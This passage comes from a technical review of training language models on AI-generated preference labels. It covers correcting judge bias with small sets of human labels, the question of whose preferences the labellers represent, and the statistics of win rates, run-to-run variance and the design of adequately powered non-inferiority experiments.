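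|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, gold reward model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% | 55% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% | 29% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% | 41% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% | 35% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% | 31% |

The correction helped in every row but usually closed less than half the gap. The last column can't be compared directly with the share of the gap that a filter closes, because the "mixed" policies had already trained on the clean fifth. On dialogue, the gains are close to the margins of error.

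The correction reduced the number of clean labels needed. On summaries, the corrected policy reached 73.4% with 10% clean labels when judged by Claude Haiku 5.5, while ordinary mixing reached 72.5% with 30%. With GPT-6 Luna as the judge, the two were about level. But the experiments didn't include a policy trained on the clean fifth alone, so they can't show whether the AI labels contributed anything.

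The same team also corrected IPO, with less consistent results. On summaries, the basic corrected version lost slightly to uncorrected IPO, with GPT-6 Luna as the judge. A version with a clean-label term added did much better, but that term also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the starting model, which may account for some of the gain.

In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) included the missing comparison and used real human labels, though for image generators. They had 5,000 pairs of images and kept the human labels on 1,250. The smaller of their two generators, trained on those 1,250 alone, scored 21.76 on PickScore, an automatic measure of image preference. Adding 3,750 AI labels lowered the score to 21.71. With the paper's debiasing correction, it rose to 21.91, about level with the 21.88 from 5,000 human labels. On a second dataset,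 where the AI judge agreed with people on 93% of pairs instead of 83%, the correction made little difference to this score.

People also compared the images blind. Leaving out ties, they preferred the corrected generator to the one trained on the uncorrected mixture 54.1% of the time overall and 57.3% on visual quality. They preferred the generator trained on all the human labels to the corrected one 54.0% of the time, so a small gap remained.

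Pham and colleagues show that the correction amounts to changing the labels on the human-labelled pairs:

$$\text{new label} = \text{AI label} + \frac{\text{all pairs}}{\text{human-labelled pairs}}\,(\text{human label} - \text{AI label})$$

With 5,000 pairs and 1,250 human labels, the multiplier is 4. If the AI label is 1 and the human label is 0, the new label is 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3. Training then moves the model strongly away from the AI's choice, because this one disagreement also represents three similar ones that nobody checked. The same multiplier applies to careless human labels.

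The correction also needs human labels that the judge hasn't trained on. A model that has learned those labels will appear to agree with people, so the measured bias will be too small. When Pham and colleagues let the image model label the remaining pairs itself, the correction raised the score only from 21.79 to 21.84. To correct a judge that learned from human labels, as Afzali and colleagues' did, researchers would have to set some of those labels aside before training it.

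*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that guards against errors elsewhere in training. With enough data, it finds the right policy as long as either the preference model or the reference policy is correct.

### Discarding, relabelling or correcting

| Approach | Main assumption | Human labels used | Effect on systematic error |
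|---|---|---|---|
| Discard doubtful AI labels | Wrong labels look doubtful | None on the pairs it sorts | Often keeps it, and can concentrate it |
| Flip rejected labels | Most rejected labels are wrong | None directly, but the checking model may need them | Keeps it if the checking model shares it |
| Send doubtful pairs to people | Wrong labels look doubtful | 6–7% in *RLTHF* | Repairs it only where doubt or retraining exposes it |
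| Correct the loss | Human-labelled pairs represent the rest, or weights can make them do so | 5–30% in the language tests | Removes it on average, given enough human labels |

When label errors are random, correcting them doesn't require people. *PLC-DPO* (2026) relabels pairs during training by estimating the chance that each label is wrong. When the researchers flipped 20% of labels at random, the method estimated an average error chance of 47% for the flipped pairs and 20% for the others. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared this method with giving doubtful pairs less weight. After one pass over data with flipped labels, both methods won about 39% of comparisons with a policy trained on clean labels, against 30% for ordinary DPO, so neither fully made up for the errors.

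Any method that has people check the most uncertain labels will have more trouble catching systematic errors. The reward model in *RLTHF* learns the judge's biases, so confident mistakes can pass as they do through a confidence filter. People also check a few pairs from the top of the list, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data, so the check might reveal a badly misaligned judge but not a moderate bias. The high final accuracy suggests that few such errors survived in these two datasets, but the result could be much worse with a stronger bias.

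Removing a known bias from an LLM judge can make its judgments worse when people share the same preference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) removed a judge's preference for length on a set of summaries where length and human scores had a correlation of 0.79, and the judge became worse at finding the best summaries. The same method helped on another benchmark, where people didn't share the judge's preference. A small set of trusted labels can show whether people share the preference in a given dataset.

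A developer could therefore start by having people label a few hundred randomly chosen pairs. With 500 pairs, the standard error on a disagreement rate is about 2 percentage points. If the judge's mistakes are mostly on close pairs, filtering or weighting is probably enough. If the mistakes follow a pattern, correction is the safer choice, provided the developer can afford more human labels. The same labels can serve as examples in the judge's prompt, as in *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

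A developer can't simply reuse the human labels from doubtful pairs to correct for the judge's bias. The judge is wrong more often on those pairs, so the labels would make its bias look larger than it is. Pham and colleagues' proof allows some pairs a higher chance of human labelling than others, but every pair needs some chance, and the developer needs a good estimate of each pair's chance.

### Whose preferences the human labels represent

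When a small set of human labels corrects a large set of AI labels, the human labellers have a lot of influence, and they are rarely a cross-section of users. One of OpenAI's four criteria for choosing labellers was agreement with its own researchers, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many preference labels come from very small groups, sometimes inside the company training the model. Even a project with more than 13,000 volunteers and 35 languages collected half its data in English.

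Using fewer human labels doesn't solve the problem, because AI judges resemble some people more than others. On questions about what is legally reasonable, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that models answered more like older, white, male and more educated respondents. The differences were modest but appeared in every model family. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that alignment on human labels preserved a model's accuracy in simulating different countries' values more consistently than alignment on GPT's labels, but didn't reliably make that accuracy more equal between countries.

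Better recruitment can help. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited raters from set demographic groups and adjusted the results to census data, much as a correction reweights responses from another source. The instructions given to annotators also matter. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) required annotators to rely only on their own opinions, whereas many projects give them a rubric. A correction based on personal opinions could treat a judge's faithful use of a rubric as bias.

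Ding and colleagues' method lets the developer decide whose preferences get the human labels. When they doubled the weight on a randomly chosen tenth of the personas, that tenth received over a third of the labels, and the training labels matched its preferences much better, but the trained policies hardly changed. In the two collections they examined, changing the priorities moved each measure by at most 0.13 points, while choosing pairs with their method instead of at random added at least 0.37. One possible reason is that the policy is given a description of each persona, so labels from one persona can help it predict another's preferences. The choice of labellers could matter more for an ordinary assistant, which has no such description and may have to give everyone the same answer.

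## How large a difference these comparisons can detect

Researchers often report "no significant difference" between filtered AI labels and human labels in these experiments. This means that chance could have produced the difference they observed, and in a small enough experiment chance could produce even a large difference. Before treating such a result as evidence that the labels are equally good, it helps to know how large a gap the experiment could have missed.

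### Chance in a win rate

Suppose raters compare two policies on $n$ prompts, with one rater per prompt, and one policy wins a share $p$ of the comparisons. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves this result from the one that unlimited prompts would give:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When a model wins 50% of comparisons on 500 prompts, the standard error is 2.2 points. The 95% margin is therefore ±4.4 points, so the true win rate could plausibly be anything from 45.6% to 54.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions beside every score, which few of the studies on AI labels do. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), which compares DPO on selected pairs with DPO on random ones, does give standard errors,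 typically 1 to 2 points per score. With standard errors of that size, two separately measured scores must differ by about 3 to 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that two policies are equal and looks for evidence against it. A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the new policy is worse by at least some margin $\delta$, and the data have to rule that out. With a margin of 2 points, the filtered-label policy passes only if the results rule out a true win rate of 48% or less against the human-label policy. The number of prompts needed is

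$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.25}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}900$$

The 1.645 gives a policy whose true win rate is 48% at most a 5% chance of passing. The 0.842 gives a policy whose true win rate is 50% an 80% chance of passing, which is the test's power. With 500 prompts, that power falls to about 23%. If the filtered policy's true win rate were 49%, the test would need 15,500 prompts, because it would have to distinguish 49% from 48%. An equivalence test, which also rules out a 2-point advantage, needs about 5,400 prompts when the true win rate is 50%.

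If one policy beats a shared opponent 66% of the time and another beats it 60% of the time, then under the Bradley–Terry model the first would beat the second about 56% of the time. Detecting that preference by comparing the two directly takes about half as many prompts as detecting the difference between their separately measured win rates. When both policies have answered the same prompts, Miller recommends analysing the difference on each prompt. This recovers some of the precision lost by measuring win rates separately, because a prompt that is easy for one policy is usually easy for the other.

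### Reconstructing a margin from p = 0.07

Lee and colleagues report no intervals for their win rates, but one footnote gives enough information to estimate the intervals roughly. It gives p = 0.07 for a two-sample t-test between two win rates on summaries, 71% with the large judge's labels and 68% with the small judge's.

A two-sided p-value of 0.07 corresponds to a difference of 1.81 standard errors. The difference was 3 points, so the standard error was 3 / 1.81 = 1.66 points. The 95% margin of error was therefore 1.96 × 1.66, or about ±3.2 points.

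Rounding makes this less certain. The unrounded win rates could differ by 2 to 4 points, and the unrounded p-value could be between 0.065 and 0.075, so the margin could be between ±2.1 and ±4.4 points.

The standard error also implies that each win rate is based on about 1,500 ratings, though the range is again wide. But all the human evaluations in the paper, over three tasks and many policies, covered only about 2,000 prompts, with three raters each. The 1,500 ratings therefore probably came from around 500 prompts, and the test may have treated three ratings of the same answers as if they were independent.

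### Why three raters do not triple the sample

If one summary is plainly better, all three raters will probably choose it, so the second and third ratings add little. Kohli applied a formula to panels of AI judges that uses the correlation between two raters' choices to calculate how many independent ratings a panel is worth. Lee and colleagues measured their raters' agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), and got 0.6 to 0.7. For three raters, the average correlation between two of them is $(3W - 1)/2$, which gives 0.40 to 0.55. By Kohli's formula, three ratings are then worth about 1.4 to 1.7 independent ones. On 500 prompts, the margin of error for a 50% result shrinks from ±4.4 points with one rater to about ±3.5 with three. With 1,500 separate prompts, each rated once, it would be ±2.5.

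Ignoring this kind of overlap can make the standard error much too small. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

If the test in the footnote ignored the overlap, the margin on a difference between two win rates is between ±4 and ±5 points rather than ±3.2. In the direct comparison on summaries, where the AI-label and human-label policies each won 50%, the margin would be about ±3.5 points, so people might prefer the human-label policy up to 53.5% of the time. The 12-point advantage of AI labels on harmless dialogue is much larger than any of these margins.

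The two main experiments on unfiltered labels may have produced different results only by chance. AlpacaFarm found a 5-point advantage for human labels, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points. The PaLM 2 experiment found no advantage on summaries, with a margin of 3 or 4 points. The results differ by 5 points, and the margin on that difference is about 6.

### Variation between training runs

More prompts and raters make the comparison between two particular policies more precise. But a developer wants to compare two sets of labels, and training again on the same labels with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different policy. The seed, a number that starts the computer's random choices, determines the order of the training pairs and the starting values of any new parameters. In reinforcement learning, it also affects which responses the policy generates during training.

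If each arm has $R$ training runs and $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two arms is $t \times s \times \sqrt{2/R}$, where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. The value of $t$ is large when $R$ is small, because a few runs give a poor estimate of $s$.

| Runs per arm | Margin on the difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot be estimated |
| 2 | ±4.3 $s$ |
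| 3 | ±2.3 $s$ |
| 5 | ±1.5 $s$ |
| 10 | ±0.9 $s$ |

Few studies report $s$ for DPO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of many methods and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The standard deviation was 2.27 points for DPO and between 0.60 and 2.41 for the variants listed with it. At 2.27 points, three runs per arm give a margin of about ±5 points. Some of this spread may not come from training. In 12 of the 20 variants, all five runs ended with exactly the same loss, so the seed seems to have had little effect on their training.

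In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), where models learned to describe their own internal activations, DPO raised two quality scores by 0.089 and 0.070. Across five seeds, these gains had standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.009, or about an eighth of the gain. An eighth of a 20-point gain in win rate would be about 2.5 points, close to the GSM8K figure, though there is no strong reason to expect the same proportion to hold for win rates. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed, which is somewhat reassuring.

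*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variance between training runs was roughly twice the variance from sampling test questions. At that ratio, the total variance is about three times what the usual formula gives, because the formula counts only question sampling. A margin of ±4.4 points should then be about ±7.6.

In methods that use a separate reward model, that model is another source of variation. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers on top of one shared language model and found that the layers assigned different rewards to the same responses. Rewards from ten fully separate models would probably vary more.

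Afzali and colleagues ran each of their experiments once because of the cost. If their win rates had a standard deviation of 2.27 points between runs, the 95% margin on the difference between two single runs would be ±6.3 points. All six differences between the top 30% of AI labels and the full set of human labels are smaller than that, and so are four of the six gains from filtering.

Averaging over the six comparisons narrows the margin to ±2.6 points if their errors are independent. Filtering's average gain over using all the AI labels is 4.7 points, which is larger than that margin. The filtered labels lead human labels by an average of only 0.4 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 points in favour of human labels to 3 points in favour of filtered ones. Even without the odd Qwen result on helpfulness, weighting by confidence leads human labels by 2.8 points, slightly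 more than its margin of ±2.4. But the six comparisons reuse some of the same pairs, so the real margins are probably wider. The 2.27 figure also comes from a smaller model on a different kind of test.

Repeating a large training run to measure how much scores vary between runs may be too expensive. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the spread in scores among the last few saved versions of a single run as a cheaper estimate. These versions share one seed and almost all of their training, so the estimate could miss some of the variation between runs.

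### An interval for the share of the gap closed

An interval around the estimated share of the gap closed shows how unreliable that estimate is when the gap is small. Suppose the policy trained on human labels scores 60%, the one trained on unfiltered AI labels scores 57%, and the one trained on filtered AI labels scores 59%, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. The estimated share is (59 − 57) / (60 − 57), or 67%.

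Fieller's method gives an interval for such a ratio by testing every possible value. If $q$ is the true share of the gap that filtering closes, then the filtered score minus the unfiltered score should equal $q$ times the difference between the human and unfiltered scores. The interval includes every $q$ for which the mismatch is less than 1.96 standard errors.

| Share tested | Mismatch (points) | Its standard error | Ratio |
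|---|---|---|---|
| −500% | 17 | 11.8 | 1.4 |
| 0% | 2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 100% | −1 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000% | −28 | 20.2 | 1.4 |

The ratio never reaches 1.96 for any value of $q$, so the interval covers every number. The estimate of 67% therefore does not show whether the filter helped or harmed. This happens because the gap, 3 points with a standard error of 2.1, could be zero. Cutting each standard error to 0.5 would give an interval from 25% to 117%, but that takes nine times the data, or about 9,600 comparisons per arm.

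The shares calculated earlier from Afzali and colleagues' results have the same weakness. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 2.27 points, three of the four (97%, 30% and 103%) have unbounded intervals. The fourth, 85% for Qwen on the combined pairs, has an interval from 26% to 200%, and including the chance error from test prompts would widen that interval. Experimenters should therefore report the differences with their intervals before any ratio.

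### When the evaluator is biased

More prompts and runs don't reduce an evaluator's bias. If an AI evaluator overrated both policies by the same amount, the bias would cancel out of the difference. But it is unlikely to cancel when a policy was trained on AI labels, because that policy has learned to produce responses that an AI judge rates highly, and the evaluator may favor the same qualities.

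An evaluator that agrees with people at a high rate can still rank two policies in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that an evaluator with 90% agreement can overrate or underrate a policy by 10 points. In the worst case, it could overrate the worse policy by 10 points and underrate the better one by 10. Guaranteeing the right order for policies 2 points apart would take 99% agreement for each policy.

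The same concern applies to the *Skywork-Reward-V2* model that Afzali and colleagues used to score dialogue. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases and found that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model was highly susceptible to several. Afzali and colleagues scored summaries with an older reward model from OpenAssistant, so their results don't all depend on one evaluator.

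### Correcting the evaluator with human labels

A sample of human comparisons can measure an evaluator's bias. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a team led by a different Lee, with Zeng and others, describes the evaluator by two numbers: the chance $q_1$ that it records a win when people would, and the chance $q_0$ that it records a loss when people would. If its raw win rate is $\hat{p}$, the corrected one is

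$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose people prefer the human-label policy to a shared opponent 66% of the time and the filtered-label policy 60% of the time. An evaluator with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$ would report 69.6% and 66.0%, so the 6-point gap would shrink to 3.6 points. The formula converts these rates back to 66% and 60%.

Now suppose the evaluator favours the filtered policy's style and recognises only 65% of its losses instead of 70%. It reports 68.0% for that policy, and correcting this with the old value of $q_0$ gives 63.3%. The corrected figures therefore show less than half of the real gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to justify using the same measured error rates for different models. It's safer to collect a human sample for each policy.

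The corrected figures are often imprecise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues reduced the bias in GPT-4.1-mini's win-rate estimates for all six models they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models. But the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to detect gaps of a few points. For a true win rate near 50%, their formula beats using the human comparisons alone only if the AI judge matches people on more than 85% of comparisons. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

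Prediction-powered inference makes better use of a mediocre evaluator. It takes the evaluator's average verdict on a large set of prompts and adds the average difference between people and the evaluator on a smaller set:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if people prefer the policy's answer and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde{s}$ is the evaluator's verdict. For example, if the evaluator gives the filtered policy a 56% win rate on 10,000 prompts, and on another 500 prompts the evaluator gives it 57% while people give it 51%, the corrected win rate is 56 + (51 − 57) = 50%. Xia and colleagues correct the training loss in the same way.

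A refined version gives the evaluator less weight when it is less reliable. With the right weight, this version never does worse than the human comparisons alone. The gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the evaluator's verdicts and people's, and each human comparison counts as at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ comparisons. When win rates are near 50% and the evaluator errs equally often in each direction, $\rho$ is twice the agreement rate minus 1.

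| Agreement with people | Worth of each human comparison | Human comparisons needed for the 2-point test |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluator | 1 | 3,900 |
| 67% | 1.13 | 3,400 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 2,900 |
| 85% | 1.96 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 2.78 | 1,400 |

The late-2026 judges that matched users' votes on about 67% of data-analysis reports would save an experimenter only about one in eight human comparisons.

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased correction can make one human label worth more than two human labels without the correction when the evaluator's agreement with the truth is no higher than the evaluated model's score. That condition fits tests with right answers better than win rates near 50%, because any useful evaluator agrees with the truth more than 50% of the time. But the table shows almost the same limit for win rates near 50%, where a factor of two requires more than 85% agreement.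 With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two for every model.

Other corrections may do somewhat better. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that, on four text-classification datasets, both prediction-powered inference and another method, DSL, usually improved on a small expert sample. DSL did better on average but was less consistent.

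### The design of an adequate experiment

An experimenter should fix the non-inferiority margin before seeing any results and make it much smaller than the advantage of human labels over unfiltered AI labels. If that advantage is 5 points, a filter that does nothing could pass with a 5-point margin. The experiment therefore needs an unfiltered arm to show that there was a gap to close. Without it, a tie between filtered and human labels might only mean that the training was too weak for any labels to matter.

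The experiment needs six arms, all starting from the same fine-tuned model. Four are the arms from the invented example at the start. The fifth uses human labels on the pairs that the filter kept, and the sixth uses human labels with the filter that works best for them. Using an existing dataset such as HH-RLHF would keep the cost of training data low. Testing two dataset sizes, perhaps 5,000 and 50,000 pairs, would show whether the answer changes with scale.

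Each repetition should use a new subset of pairs and, if the AI judge was trained on human labels, a newly trained judge. Otherwise all the runs would share one judge, which may be unusually good or bad by chance. Within a repetition, every arm should use the same subset and seed, so that some of the variation cancels out when the arms are compared.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on how much the policies vary. The table gives this number for the main test, which compares filtered and human labels directly, if the two perform equally well and seeds vary independently between arms. The test has 80% power and a 5% chance of passing a policy exactly at the margin.

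| Margin | If runs vary by 1 point | If runs vary by 2.27 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 runs per arm, 1,400 comparisons | 6 runs per arm, 2,100 comparisons |
| 3 points | 6 runs per arm, 3,500 comparisons | 15 runs per arm, 4,100 comparisons |
| 2 points | 10 runs per arm, 7,300 comparisons | 30 runs per arm, 9,300 comparisons |

The comparison counts are totals over all runs, and each comparison uses a different prompt. A 3-point margin looks like the best compromise for models of a few billion parameters. A pilot with four or five runs would show which column applies. The arms outside the main test can have fewer runs. At a dollar or more each, 4,100 human comparisons would cost several thousand dollars, much less than human labels for 50,000 pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of which pairs to label during DPO, already reports means and variances over several seeds.

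One rater per prompt is the best use of a fixed number of ratings, as long as there are enough prompts. A second rater should judge a few hundred of the prompts to measure agreement. The raters should come from the population that the policy will serve, and should not be the people who labelled the training pairs. If an AI evaluator supplements them, it should come from a different model family than the labelling judge, and human comparisons should be used to correct it.

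The experimenter also has to choose the filter's threshold beforehand, using separate runs. If five thresholds are equally good and each gets one run, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 2.27 points, the best of the five will on average score about 2.6 points above the true level by luck. Testing many methods also requires a stricter standard for significance. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, the variant ORPO beat ordinary DPO by 4.1 points over five seeds (p = 0.013), but this was not significant after correcting for the number of variants tested.

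With a 3-point margin, the filtered policy passes if the lower end of the 90% interval for its win rate against the human-label policy is above 47%. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, which matches the one-sided test. An interval from 47.5% to 49.5% would mean that filtered labels are slightly worse but within the margin set in advance. The experimenter should report an interval from 45% to 52% as inconclusive, not as a tie.
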